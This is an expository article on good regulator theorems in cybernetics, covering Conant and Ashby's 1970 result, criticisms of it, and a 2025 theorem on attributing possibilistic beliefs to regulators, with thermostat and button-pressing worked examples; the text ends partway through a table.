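# Good regulator theorems that interpret regulators as having beliefs

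## The original theorem and the idea of attributing beliefs

A regulator is a system that keeps something within acceptable limits. For example, a thermostat keeps a room near 21 °C, and a cow's body keeps its blood at a steady temperature. A well-known claim in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, is that a regulator can succeed only if it is, or contains, a model of what it regulates. Attempts to prove some version of this claim are called "good regulator theorems", after the first, which Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970.

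Conant and Ashby looked for a resemblance between a regulator and the system it regulates. More than fifty years later, in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) asked instead whether an outside observer can treat the regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings. They proved that this is possible for every successful regulator, given a fairly minimal definition of success. They changed the question partly because the original theorem has faults and partly because some simple machines seem to work without any model.

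### What Conant and Ashby proved

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, wanted to move model-making "from optional to compulsory". Researchers were already modelling systems such as the air traffic around New York and the hormones of pregnant sheep, but a sceptic could object that another method would have worked as well. The theorem was meant to rule out that objection. Conant and Ashby also concluded that a brain that regulates efficiently for its owner's survival must learn by forming models of its environment, and that neurophysiologists could look for these models.

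Conant and Ashby found it hard to define "model". A map of an underground railway distorts distances and keeps only the connections, but it is still a model of the railway. They settled on defining a model in general through a structure-preserving map, or homomorphism, which translates states of the original system into states of the model. Letting the original take a step and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then letting the model take the corresponding step. Several states of the original may translate into one state of the model, so the model can be simpler than the original.

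The theorem proves less than this. Conant and Ashby consider a regulator whose responses combine with events in a system to produce outcomes, and they call the regulator optimal when it makes the outcomes as uniform as possible. They prove that the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same event, so there is a mapping from the system's events to the regulator's responses. If the regulator and the system both react directly to the same outside disturbance, Conant and Ashby take this mapping to be a homomorphism. If the regulator learns of the disturbance only through the system, they claim only that its responses are a translated version of the system's events.

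The proof covers only the simplest good regulators, although the paper's title refers to every good regulator. In Conant and Ashby's example, a hunter shoots at a pheasant. Suppose the hunter could bring down a certain bird equally well with either of two shots, and tosses a coin to choose. This hunter succeeds as often as one who always fires the same shot, but no mapping exists from the bird's flight to the hunter's response, because the hunter sometimes responds to the same flight with one shot and sometimes with the other. Conant and Ashby acknowledge this, but call such regulators "unnecessarily complex" and exclude them. The mathematician John Baez noted in a 2016 blog post that the paper does not establish its title, and Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, called the title and summary possibly the most misleading on any mathematics paper Wentworth had seen.

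Wentworth had two further complaints. First, the paper introduces a regulator that receives information about disturbances, but the proof tacitly assumes that it receives the complete state of the system. Second, the required mapping can be trivial, since a regulator that copies its input to its output counts as a model of whatever it copies. Assuming that the regulator's inputs are enough to work out the system's state fixes the first problem. Even then, Wentworth argues, the result only shows that the regulator behaves like one that works out the state and then acts on it, which leaves open whether it works anything out internally.

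The slogan still influenced control theory, biology, artificial intelligence and cognitive science, as Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) mention in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*. *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* points out that cognitive scientists have cited the theorem as seemingly mathematical support for the importance of internal models, an idea that had previously rested only on intuition.

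### Agents with no model in sight

Meanwhile Artificial Life, a field that studies living things by building simulated and robotic imitations of them, was producing agents that seemed to need no such thing. In his book *Vehicles*, the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined small carts with a light sensor and a motor on each side. If the only wiring connects each sensor to the motor on the opposite side, and more light makes that motor run faster, the cart turns towards a lamp and speeds towards it.

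Randall Beer's evolved agents are a harder case because they have some internal activity to inspect. In a simulation that Beer analysed in 2003, an agent moves from side to side to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. An evolutionary algorithm, which keeps and mutates the better performers over many generations, tuned the agent's small neural network. Beer explained the agent's skill by how the network, body and falling object change together, without appealing to an inner representation of circles. *A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) describes another example, in which two types of artificial organism evolved in the same simple environment. One type has purely feedforward wiring, with no loop that could retain past inputs.

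These agents do not strictly refute Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem, which concerns optimal regulators in a narrow setting, because nobody has shown that a light-seeking cart is optimal in the required sense. The cart even technically meets the theorem's requirement, since its wheel speeds are a fixed function of the lamp's position. But in that case "model" means little more than "dependable response", and an engineer or a neurophysiologist learns almost nothing from the theorem. If "model" means something richer, such as an inner stand-in for the lamp that the cart could consult, then the cart reaches the lamp without one. The examples therefore count against the claim that people took from the title, and they make it doubtful that the theorem extends much beyond its original setting.

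Virgo and colleagues avoid this problem by distinguishing between *being* a model and *having* one. They take the distinction from *Being a beast machine* (Seth and Tsakiris, 2018), a paper on how regulation of the body underlies the sense of self. A clockwork orrery is a model of the solar system because its parts move as the planets do. An astronomer has a model of the solar system because the astronomer's states encode expectations about where the planets are, and observations change those expectations. Conant and Ashby's homomorphism is a version of being a model, whereas Virgo and colleagues build their theorem on having one. They concede, however, that one might describe their regulators as merely *being* models, because the expectations in their theory depend on how an observer chooses to interpret the system.

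### What it means to attribute a belief

For example, a car park might have 100 spaces and one gate, with a counter that adds one when a car drives in and subtracts one when a car drives out. When the count reaches 100, the counter keeps the barrier down for arriving cars. The counter is a regulator because it stops the number of cars from exceeding the number of spaces, and the car park is its environment.

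An observer who sees the counter at 63 might say that it "believes" there are 63 cars inside. A belief here is the set of environment states that the believer holds to be possible. At 63 the set has one member, which amounts to certainty. A larger set would express doubt, and the set of all states would express complete ignorance. Because the set attaches no probabilities to its members, this is called *possibilistic* belief. The Bayesian counterpart is a probability distribution over the states. Neither kind of belief implies feelings, language or an internal picture of the parked cars.

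A careful reasoner updates such a set when a new signal arrives. For each state that was possible a moment ago, the reasoner works out which state would have followed and what signal the change would have produced. The reasoner discards the states that would have produced a different signal from the one received, and the states that follow from the rest make up the new belief. For example, a reasoner who was certain there were 63 cars and learns that one has left is now certain there are 62. Virgo and colleagues also let the reasoner forget, meaning hold a vaguer belief than the evidence supports, but the reasoner may not rule out a state that the evidence leaves open.

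To attribute beliefs to a regulator, the observer draws up a table, called an *interpretation map*, that pairs each of the regulator's internal states with a belief. Whenever a signal moves the regulator from one state to the next, the new state's belief must be one that the careful reasoner could have reached from the old state's belief. The table is *consistent* if this holds for every state and signal. A table that reads each number on the counter as exactly that number of cars is consistent. One that pairs 63 with 63 cars and 62 with ten cars fails, because the counter goes from 63 to 62 when a single car leaves. The observer chooses the table, but how the counter works determines whether that table is consistent.

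Usually more than one table passes. The observer could also read each number on the counter as "at most that many cars". If the belief is "at most 63" and a car arrives, the strict conclusion is "between 1 and 64". The table drops the lower limit and moves to "at most 64", which the rule on forgetting permits. This vaguer belief is still enough to keep the car park from overfilling. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) argue in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* that a system's dynamics cannot settle which of these beliefs it really holds. If anything settles it, it is something outside the system, such as what the designer intended.

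Consistency is also a weaker requirement than truth. Suppose drivers find a gap in the hedge and start coming in uncounted. The counter shows 63 but there are 70 cars inside, so the attributed belief is false. It is still consistent because it keeps changing exactly as it should for a car park with a single gate. That single-gate car park is the *attributed model*, the environment that the observer interprets the counter as believing it is in. The attributed model need not match the counter's actual environment.

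The idea of attributing beliefs to systems owes much to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In his terms, we take the *physical stance* towards a system when we explain its behaviour by the laws that govern its physical parts, and the *intentional stance* when we disregard the parts and treat the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett recommends the intentional stance where it improves prediction. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, instead ask whether the attributed beliefs and goals are consistent with the system's physical dynamics.

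### From "as-if" agency to the recast claim

The work that led to the new theorem began with two papers by Simon McGregor, from 2016 and 2017, on what he called "as-if" agency. A system is an as-if agent, relative to some formal theory of rationality, when its effects on its surroundings are roughly the decisions that the theory would recommend. This definition lets one study a thermostat without settling whether it is truly an agent, which philosophers and engineers had long disputed. In 2021, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor turned from outward behaviour to internal states. They introduced interpretation maps and the consistency test in a probabilistic form, for systems that only observe. Biehl and Virgo added goals and actions a year later. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), McGregor, timorl and Virgo returned to behaviour alone and asked which combinations of beliefs and goals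 would make a given behaviour optimal. They supplied the proofs in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025). In March 2025, Baltieri and colleagues showed that a controller which contains a model in the control theorist's sense can also be interpreted as having possibilistic beliefs. They had to assume, among other things, that the controller can observe the whole state of the system it controls. The theorem that Virgo and colleagues published that August does not need this assumption, which matters because no animal or robot senses the whole of its surroundings.

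Their claim applies to an agent and an environment that affect each other in discrete steps, without randomness. The observer first chooses a *good set*, meaning the joint states of agent and environment that count as success. The good set may concern the environment (the temperature of a room), the agent itself (the temperature of its own body) or both together. The agent is a good regulator if there is at least one joint starting state from which the pair remains in the good set for ever. Whenever that is so, the observer can pair every internal state of the agent with a set of environment states, its attributed belief, in such a way that three conditions hold:

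- The beliefs change as correct updating on the environment's actual dynamics demands, with forgetting allowed.
- Whatever state the agent is in, every environment state that it "believes" possible counts as success when combined with that state of the agent.
- At least one of the agent's states receives a belief that is not the empty set, so the interpretation does not consist of contradictions throughout.

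The claim guarantees one interpretation of this kind and allows others, including some whose attributed model differs from the real environment. It does not guarantee that the beliefs are interesting, since they may be the same whatever state the agent is in. Virgo and colleagues can extend the theorem to agents like Braitenberg's and Beer's because they allow models that are more or less trivial in this way.

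## Describing an agent, its environment and its goal

Before attributing beliefs to a regulator, an observer needs an exact description of the regulator, its environment and its goal. Virgo and colleagues build this description from a few sets and functions. The observer has to choose where the agent ends, what counts as success, and which way of succeeding to attribute to the agent, because the physics of the system does not determine these. A thermostat in a single room illustrates how this works.

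### Drawing the boundary

The observer first decides which part of the world is the agent and treats everything else that matters as the environment. Actions and sensor values cross the boundary between the two, so where the observer draws it determines the agent's set of actions, A, and its set of sensor values, S. For example, if the agent is only the box on the wall, the heater is part of the environment and an action is an electrical signal to it, but if the agent includes the heater, an action is the warmth that the heater gives off.

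Ashby (1952), in *Design for a Brain*, called the line between organism and environment partly conceptual, and to that extent arbitrary. When a mechanic with an artificial arm repairs an engine, one can count the arm as part of the mechanic or as part of the machinery the mechanic is struggling with. Ashby was even willing to treat the bones in a sculptor's arm as part of the environment of the sculptor's nervous system. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, consider a learning program that contains a neural network. The boundary can enclose the whole network or only its last few layers, and the program's optimal policy can depend on this choice.

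The choice of boundary matters because the attributed beliefs are about the environment. An observer who draws the wide boundary counts the heater as part of the thermostat, so they cannot interpret the thermostat as having beliefs about the heater.

### Two machines and one step of time

With the narrow boundary in place, the observer describes the agent as a *Moore machine*, a type of system whose output depends only on its current state. It has three parts:

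- a set X of internal states
- a readout function r: X → A, which gives the action for each state
- an update function u: X × S → X, which gives the next state from the current state and the sensor value.

Suppose the thermostat has the states "on", "off" and "tripped". The readout is "heat" when the thermostat is on and "no heat" otherwise. The thermostat's sensor value is "cold" at 20 °C or below, "warm" at 24 °C or above, and "mild" in between. Cold switches the thermostat on, warm switches it off, and mild leaves it as it was. The tripped state means that a safety cut-out has disabled the thermostat, which then stays tripped whatever it senses.

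The environment is a *Mealy machine*, which consists of a set Y of states and an evolution function e: Y × A → Y × S that maps the current state and an input to the next state and an output. Here Y is the set of possible room temperatures, in whole degrees from 0 to 40. Heating raises the temperature by one degree per step and no heating lowers it by one, except at the ends of the scale, where it stays put. The sensor value depends on the new temperature.

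Coupling the machines produces a single system whose state is a pair (x, y), one state from each side. Its update map is

h(x, y) = (u(x, s), y′), where (y′, s) = e(y, r(x)).

Suppose a time step starts with the thermostat on and the room at 23 °C. The readout r gives the action "heat". The evolution function e takes 23 and "heat" and returns the new temperature, 24, together with the sensor value "warm". The update function u takes "on" and "warm" and returns "off". So h(on, 23) = (off, 24).

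Using two kinds of machine lets the action, the room's response and the sensor reading all happen within one step. If both were Mealy machines, the action could depend on the sensor value and vice versa, so neither could be determined first. Virgo and colleagues stress that nothing about Moore machines is inherently agent-like. They could have used Moore machines for both sides, with a slight loss of generality, or swapped the two types.

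Each machine takes inputs from the other, but the pair takes none from outside, so the observer must include in Y everything outside the agent that affects what happens. If the weather cools the room, the weather belongs in the environment's state. *Viability Space Decomposition* (2026) describes the same arrangement in continuous time, where the parts have inputs that vary but the whole is fully determined, and can in principle be partitioned in any way.

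### Choosing what counts as success

An experimenter could test everything described so far, but not the goal, because it concerns what should happen. The observer expresses the goal as a good set G, a subset of X × Y. If the thermostat's job is to keep the room between 19 °C and 25 °C, then G contains every pair in which the temperature lies in that range, whatever the thermostat's state. With three thermostat states and seven whole-degree temperatures in that range, G has 21 members.

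Virgo and colleagues define success over pairs because living things mostly regulate themselves. Ashby called the quantities that an animal must keep within limits its *essential variables*, and said that the animal survives as long as none of them leaves its limits. Human blood glucose, for example, should stay between about 0.06 and 0.18 per cent. Blood glucose is part of the agent's own state, so G contains every pair in which x is within limits, whatever the state of the environment. Other goals depend on the states of both the agent and the environment. A low body temperature is normal for a hedgehog hibernating in winter but a sign of trouble in summer, so a good set can include low temperatures paired with winter and exclude those paired with summer.

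The good set might come from a designer's specification for a robot, or it might represent a biologist's hypothesis about what evolution has favoured in an organism. Ashby thought an observer could identify the essential variables by starting many animals of one species in different states and seeing which large changes fade away and which grow until the animal is no longer recognisably the same machine. Such experiments can reveal what an animal needs to survive, but the observer still decides that survival is the goal.

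### Finding the starting states that succeed

Whether the thermostat succeeds depends on the starting states of both the thermostat and the room. If the thermostat is on and the room is at 22 °C, the temperature will cycle between 20 °C and 24 °C forever. If the thermostat has tripped and the room is at 22 °C, the temperature will fall to 18 °C on the fourth step. Both starting combinations are in the good set, but the system stays in that set only if it starts from the first.

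Virgo and colleagues handle this with *forward-closed* sets. A set V of joint states is forward-closed if h(v) is in V for every v in V, so a system that starts in V never leaves. A *regulating set* R is a nonempty forward-closed subset of G, and the agent is a good regulator if such a set exists. In their work on control theory, Baltieri and colleagues impose the stricter condition that the system must eventually enter the target states and remain there from every starting state. The thermostat meets the first condition but not the stricter one, because it never recovers once its cut-out has tripped. Without the cut-out, it would meet both.

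When G is finite, a simple procedure finds the largest regulating set. Start with all of G. Delete every joint state whose successor lies outside what remains, and repeat until a round deletes nothing. For the thermostat, these temperatures survive:

| | With "on" | With "off" | With "tripped" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 19–25 | 19–25 | 19–25 |
| After round 1 | 19–24 | 20–25 | 20–25 |
| After round 2 | 19–24 | 20–25 | 21–25 |
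| After round 7 | 19–24 | 20–25 | none |

The first round removes the states that fail on the next step, such as the thermostat being on at 25 °C. The second round removes the state in which the thermostat is tripped at 20 °C, because it leads to the tripped state at 19 °C, which the first round removed, and so on up the temperature scale. The eighth round removes nothing, leaving twelve joint states.

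The procedure must stop, because G is finite and every round but the last deletes something. The remaining set is forward-closed, since every survivor's successor also survives. Every regulating set starts inside G, and as long as all of it remains, each member's successor remains too, so no round can delete any of its members. The survivors therefore include every regulating set, and if there are any survivors, they form the largest one. If there are none, the agent is not a good regulator for that G.

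Control engineers use the same idea to prove that systems are safe. Janak and Açıkmeşe (2019), in *Maximal Invariant Set Computation and Design for Markov Chains*, note that the largest such set consists of exactly the starting states from which the system stays safe forever. Stopping the procedure after k rounds gives a weaker guarantee, because the remaining states are those from which the system stays safe for at least the next k steps. Wang and Axehill (2026), in *The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions*, point out that the procedure may never finish if there are infinitely many states. For example, a countdown might start from any positive whole number and fail when it reaches zero. Each round deletes only the smallest remaining number, so the procedure never finishes, even though every starting number eventually leads to failure.

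Engineers often need to find a controller, and the deletion rule is then less strict. *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) describes a version that deletes state-action pairs, so a state survives as long as at least one action keeps the system among the surviving states. Virgo and colleagues take the agent as given. Its readout function has already fixed the action, so a state can be deleted even if another action would have kept the room among the surviving states.

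An observer may prefer a smaller regulating set to the largest one. In the thermostat's case, the eight joint states of its normal cycle (on at 20 to 23 °C, off at 21 to 24 °C) form a regulating set by themselves. An observer who has watched the thermostat for an hour may prefer this set because it describes the pair's actual behaviour more closely. A particular set may also be far easier to prove forward-closed than the largest set is to find, since an agent with ten on–off components and an environment with twenty have about a billion joint states. The observer reads the agent's beliefs off the regulating set, so different sets yield different beliefs.

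### Why the agent gets the credit

The definition of a good regulator treats agent and environment alike. If the labels were swapped, the same twelve joint states that make the thermostat a good regulator would make the room one. Ashby had noticed a related difficulty, that stability is a property of a whole system and not of any part. For example, the designer of a gas thermostat has to consider a chain of six effects, from how the temperature changes the size of a capsule to how the flame warms that capsule. Even when five of them are settled, whether the temperature holds steady or runs away depends on the sixth. Two systems that are each unstable can also form a stable whole.

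Virgo and colleagues reply that calling the agent the regulator is a *stance*, similar to Dennett's intentional stance. The observer chooses to treat one of the two machines as if it were an agent with the goal G, and another observer could choose differently. This answer is coherent for a theory of what observers can consistently attribute, but it means that a "good regulator" in this sense need not do anything useful. A thermostat with its wires cut, hanging in a cave that stays at 22 °C all year, is a good regulator of the cave. If the observer counts every joint state as success, every agent is a good regulator.

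Abel and colleagues raise the same worry about goals in general. One can say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C has the goal of doing so, and that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. They argue that separating meaningful goals from meaningless ones requires a further principle, such as how useful it is to describe the system as pursuing a goal. The definition of a good regulator contains no such principle. Virgo and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the observer's role, but their theorem does not depend on any of them.

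### Noise, and regulators that fail now and then

Other researchers measure regulation by degree. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, compares a record of the system's output with the record it would produce without the regulator. The score is the drop in algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that generates the record. The thermostat in the cave scores zero, because it makes no difference to the temperature. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* stays closer to Conant and Ashby and takes the regulator's aim to be minimising the entropy, or unpredictability, of an output. But any steady output has low complexity and low entropy, even the temperature of a room stuck at 5 °C. Unlike a good set, neither measure specifies which temperatures are acceptable.

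The drawback of using a good set in this way is that it allows no partial success. A thermostat that lets the room reach 26 °C for one minute every year, whatever state it starts from, counts as a failure, just like one that never turns the heating on.

Noise makes this more serious, since the theory of Virgo and colleagues has no randomness. Limited noise is manageable. Wang and Axehill require every possible successor of a state to stay inside the set, so the procedure deletes a state if any of its successors falls outside. If a draught may lower the room's temperature by an extra degree on any step, the largest regulating set shrinks only from twelve joint states to eleven, losing the one in which the thermostat is off at 20 °C. But if a draught could be of any size, however rarely, every joint state would have some successor outside the good set. The procedure would then delete every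 state, and no thermostat, however reliable, would count as a good regulator.

Janak and Açıkmeşe avoid this by tracking probabilities instead of individual states. The probabilities of a random system's states can change in a completely predictable way, so one can set limits on them and run the deletion procedure on whole probability distributions. An observer could then require, say, that the chance of the room being too cold never exceeds one per cent. However, the resulting set contains distributions, so one can no longer look up which temperatures go with which state of the thermostat. Virgo and colleagues say that their results would extend easily to machines with several possible next states and no probabilities, but that an extension to random systems is "not obvious".

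## Deriving beliefs from successful regulation

Once an observer has found a regulating set, they can take the belief of each agent state to be the set of all environment states that the regulating set pairs with it. The thermostat's largest regulating set pairs "on" with 19 to 24 °C, "off" with 20 to 25 °C and "tripped" with no temperature. The observer therefore interprets a thermostat that is on as believing that the room is between 19 and 24 °C.

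Virgo and colleagues prove that beliefs found in this way always change as a careful reasoner's would, and that according to these beliefs the agent always meets its goal. They also prove the converse, that an agent with such beliefs about its real environment is a good regulator. The proof is short because it mostly translates statements about pairs of states into statements about beliefs, but it needs exact definitions of careful reasoning and of a goal as the agent "sees" it.

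### Updating a set of possibilities

The attributed model is a Mealy machine with a set of states Z, an evolution function f: Z × A → Z × S, and the same actions A and sensor values S as the real environment (Y, e). Consider a reasoner who knows that the environment is in one of the states in a set B, takes an action a, and then receives a sensor value s.

The reasoner applies f to each state in B and keeps the next states that come with the value s:

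update(B, a, s) = {z′ ∈ Z : (z′, s) = f(z, a) for some z ∈ B}.

This set is the exact posterior, the most precise belief that the evidence supports. For example, if the room is between 19 and 24 °C and the heater is on, the next temperature will be between 20 and 25 °C. A mild reading means 21 to 23 °C, so the exact posterior is {21, 22, 23}.

The reasoner may then forget some of this and adopt any set that contains the exact posterior. Virgo and colleagues suggest that a reasoner might do this because the task no longer requires the details. The thermostat shows that the theorem needs forgetting. After a mild reading the thermostat is still on, so the observer has to attribute the same belief as before, 19 to 24 °C, even though a perfect reasoner would have narrowed it to 21 to 23 °C. If forgetting were forbidden, "on" would need a belief that stays the same when every temperature in it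 rises by one degree and the reasoner discards those outside 21 to 23 °C. No non-empty set has this property, because its lowest temperature would have to come from a temperature one degree lower that was also in the set.

Forgetting may only add possibilities, because dropping a state that the evidence leaves open could turn a true belief into a false one.

Sets of possibilities are a less common way of representing uncertainty than probabilities, but Baltieri and colleagues point out that they have a long history in control theory, artificial intelligence and automata theory.

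### Consistent belief maps

A belief map ψ (the Greek letter psi) is an interpretation map written as a function, which assigns a set ψ(x) of model states to each agent state x. Virgo and colleagues call it consistent if, for every agent state x and every sensor value s,

update(ψ(x), r(x), s) ⊆ ψ(u(x, s)),

where ⊆ means "is contained in". On the left is the exact posterior, and on the right is the belief attributed to the state that the agent actually moves to. The thermostat has three states and three sensor values, so checking a belief map for it takes nine comparisons.

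This condition does not involve the real environment, so the car park counter could keep updating consistently after drivers found the gap in the hedge.

If the model is the real environment, the belief ψ(x) is true whenever it contains the environment's actual state, and a map is consistent if a true belief is never followed by a false one. The definition does not require beliefs to be precise, so a map that assigns the set of all environment states to every agent state is always consistent.

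### From forward-closed sets to beliefs

Now take any set R of joint states and define a belief map from it by

ψ(x) = {y ∈ Y : (x, y) ∈ R}.

Lemma 3.2 in the paper by Virgo and colleagues is that R is forward-closed if and only if this ψ is consistent, with the real environment (Y, e) as the model. The proof rewrites the first condition until it becomes the second:

1. R is forward-closed when, for every pair (x, y) in R, the next pair (u(x, s), y′) is also in R. Here y′ and s are the next environment state and the sensor value, so (y′, s) = e(y, r(x)).
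2. By the definition of ψ, the pair (x, y) is in R exactly when y is in ψ(x), and the next pair is in R exactly when y′ is in ψ(u(x, s)). The condition therefore becomes: for every x and every y in ψ(x), the next state y′ is in ψ(u(x, s)).
3. For a given x, group the states in ψ(x) by the sensor value they lead to. The condition now becomes: for every x and every s, all the next states that come with s are in ψ(u(x, s)).
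4. The next states that come with s are exactly the members of update(ψ(x), r(x), s). So the condition is that update(ψ(x), r(x), s) ⊆ ψ(u(x, s)) for every x and s, which is the definition of consistency.

Each line is equivalent to the one before, so the argument works in both directions.

The third step accounts for the agent's limited view of its surroundings. Many environment states may produce the same sensor value, and the agent then moves to the same new state whichever of them occurred. The agent doesn't have to tell them apart, because the proof only requires the new state's belief to include every environment state that might have followed.

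An observer can also reverse the translation, recovering R from any belief map ψ about the real environment by listing every pair (x, y) in which y belongs to ψ(x). Every consistent belief map on the real environment therefore comes from exactly one forward-closed set.

The lemma resembles an argument in some versions of the free energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that living things behave as if they were minimising surprise. In those versions, a map from a system's internal states to beliefs about the outside arises from a steady state, much as ψ arises from a forward-closed set. Virgo and colleagues say their work grew partly out of an attempt to remove approximations and technical assumptions from Friston's 2019 account, but they do not know whether the two results are precisely related.

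### Adding the goal

To interpret a system as a regulator, the observer attributes a goal to it as well as beliefs. The goal is specified by a normative map φ, which assigns to each agent state x the set φ(x) of model states that count as success when the agent is in state x. If φ(x) is empty, the agent "wants" never to be in state x. If φ(x) is Z, the set of all model states, being in state x is success whatever the environment is doing. The normative map does not have to satisfy any consistency condition, because goals, unlike beliefs, do not change in response to evidence.

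Virgo and colleagues call an agent a subjective good regulator, relative to a model, a consistent belief map ψ and a normative map φ, if two conditions hold:

- ψ(x) ⊆ φ(x) for every agent state x
- ψ(x₀) is non-empty for at least one agent state x₀.

Suppose the agent starts in x₀. By the first condition, it believes it is succeeding. It then acts and receives a sensor value that its model allows. Consistency ensures that the belief attributed to its new state covers everything that could have happened, and by the first condition all of it counts as success. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so from the agent's attributed point of view, each action it takes is safe.

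To connect this with actual success, the observer again uses the real environment as the model, reads ψ off the regulating set, and reads φ off the good set in the same way:

φ(x) = {y ∈ Y : (x, y) ∈ G}.

The main theorem, Theorem 3.4, is that the two definitions of success agree. If R is a regulating set for the good set G, then these two maps make the agent a subjective good regulator, and the converse also holds. Each part of one definition matches a part of the other:

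| Condition on the joint states | Condition on the beliefs |
|---|---|
| R is forward-closed | ψ is consistent |
| R is non-empty | ψ(x) is non-empty for at least one x |
| R is contained in G | ψ(x) ⊆ φ(x) for every x |

The lemma proves the match in the first row. For the second row, R contains a pair (x, y) exactly when y is in ψ(x), so R has a member if and only if some belief does. For the third row, R is contained in G when every pair (x, y) in R is also in G. By the definitions of the two maps, this means that for every x, every y in ψ(x) is also in φ(x).

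The belief condition came from asking what a person who knows only the actions and sensor values could conclude. It was not designed to match forward-closed sets, but it turned out to be the same condition. This is a reason to think the theorem does more than rename its assumptions, even though its proof is short and Virgo and colleagues themselves describe the two maps as the regulating set and the good set "in disguise". The equivalence is also useful in practice, because an observer who suspects that an agent is reliable can propose a belief map on the real environment and check it one state and sensor value at a time. If the map is consistent, is non-empty somewhere and never allows a failed state, then the agent succeeds from every joint state in which its belief is true.

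The equivalence depends on using the same environment on both sides. The car park counter is a subjective good regulator relative to a car park with one gate, but the real car park can overfill once the gap in the hedge appears.

The goal need not concern the environment. For an animal that only has to keep its blood glucose within limits, φ(x) is the set of all environment states when x is within the limits, and empty when it is not. The animal's beliefs generally still place a condition on the environment. For example, if an animal with very low blood glucose will survive only when food is within reach, the regulating set pairs that state only with environments in which food is within reach. Virgo and colleagues conclude informally that every good regulator of itself must have a model of its environment.

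Unlike ordinary beliefs, those attributed using the largest regulating set describe what must be true for the agent to succeed. With this set, ψ(x) contains every environment state from which the agent, starting in state x, would succeed forever. The hungry animal in the example "believes" that food is near because it would otherwise fail, even if it has not seen or smelled any. What the agent has sensed matters only through the requirement that the beliefs change consistently.

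### Empty beliefs and impossible sensor values

The thermostat's tripped state has an empty belief, since no regulating set includes it. Virgo and colleagues call an empty belief "absurd" and compare it to believing that 0 = 1, because no state of the environment could make it true. Since an empty belief contains no environment states, it automatically satisfies both ψ(x) ⊆ φ(x) and the consistency condition. If every belief were empty, ψ would still be consistent and would never conflict with the goal, so the definition of a subjective good regulator requires at least one non-empty belief.

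The belief of an agent with a non-empty belief cannot become absurd as long as the agent receives only sensor values that its belief and model allow. Each such value is paired with at least one possible next state, which the next belief must include.

Baltieri and colleagues avoid absurd beliefs by allowing only non-empty sets. The observer would then need a regulating set that includes every state of the agent, and a thermostat with a cut-out would not have one. The observer could still leave the tripped state out of the description, but allowing empty beliefs makes this unnecessary.

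A sensor value is *subjectively impossible* if the agent's current belief and attributed model rule it out. For example, the regulating set for the thermostat's normal cycle pairs "on" with 20 to 23 °C. After another step of heating, the thermostat expects 21 to 24 °C, so a cold reading is subjectively impossible. If someone opens a window and causes one anyway, the exact posterior is empty. The empty set is contained in every set, so the consistency condition allows any belief to follow. Here the thermostat stays on, and the observer still attributes to it the belief that the room is between 20 and 23 °C, even if the room is now 18 °C.

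The idea comes from the probabilistic theory that Virgo and colleagues published in 2021, in which Bayes' rule likewise gives no answer when something happens that the reasoner considered impossible. They compared this to the logical principle that any statement follows from a contradiction. They also considered two alternatives, neither of which the 2025 theorem adopts. One was to leave some of the agent's states uninterpreted, so that a shock could lead to no belief instead of an arbitrary one. The other was to add conditions to ensure that the belief after an impossible input still means something.

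This gap does not affect an agent that starts in its regulating set and stays in the environment from which the observer derived its beliefs. The agent's belief starts true and stays true, so the agent receives only sensor values that the belief allowed. The gap matters when the environment changes or the attributed model is wrong, which is also when one might most want to know how an agent revises its beliefs.

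### A worked example with two buttons

The thermostat's beliefs are rather vague. In the following small example, the agent has to remember something that it can no longer sense.

The environment has five states, A0, B0, A, B and F, where F means failure. The agent presses one of two buttons at each step and then looks at a lamp, which shows 1, shows 2 or stays dark. The environment works as follows:

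- In A0, either button leads to A, and the lamp shows 1.
- In B0, either button leads to B, and the lamp shows 2.
- In A, button 1 leads to B and button 2 leads to F.
- In B, button 2 leads to A and button 1 leads to F.
- F is permanent.

The lamp stays dark in every step that starts from A, B or F. So it reveals once whether the environment has entered A or B, and the agent must then press the right buttons without further help.

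The agent has three states. In U it presses button 1, then moves to P if the lamp shows 1, moves to Q if it shows 2, and stays in U if it is dark. In P it presses button 1 and moves to Q. In Q it presses button 2 and moves to P. The moves from P and Q do not depend on the lamp. Each entry below is the joint state that follows from the agent state in its row and the environment state in its column:

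| | A0 | B0 | A | B | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | (P, A) | (Q, B) | (U, B) | (U, F) | (U, F) |
| P | (Q, A) | (Q, B) | (Q, B) | (Q, F) | (Q, F) |
| Q | (P, A) | (P, B) | (P, F) | (P, A) | (P, F) |

The goal is never to be in F. Three of the 15 joint states include F, so the good set has 12 members. The first round of the deletion procedure removes (U, B), (P, B) and (Q, A), which lead directly to F, leaving nine. The second round removes (U, A), (P, A0) and (Q, B0), which lead to states removed in the first round, leaving six. The third round removes nothing, so these six form the largest regulating set.

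An observer who knows that the agent always starts in U, with the environment in A0 or B0, might prefer a smaller set. Those two starting points lead only to (P, A) and (Q, B), which then alternate forever. The regulating set is therefore {(U, A0), (U, B0), (P, A), (Q, B)}, and the beliefs are

ψ(U) = {A0, B0}, ψ(P) = {A}, ψ(Q) = {B}.

So the agent begins by not knowing which of two states the environment is in, and the lamp settles the matter. Since the goal does not depend on the agent's state, φ assigns {A0, B0, A, B} to each of U, P and Q, and all three beliefs lie within it. It remains to check the updates:

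| Agent state | Belief | Button | Lamp | Exact posterior | Next state | Its belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | {A0, B0} | 1 | 1 | {A} | P | {A} |
| U | {A0, B0} | 1 | 2 | {B} | Q | {B} |
| U | {A0, B0} | 1 | dark | empty | U | {A0, B0} |
| P | {A} | 1 | dark | {B} | Q | {B} |
| P | {A} | 1 | 1 or 2 | empty | Q | {B} |
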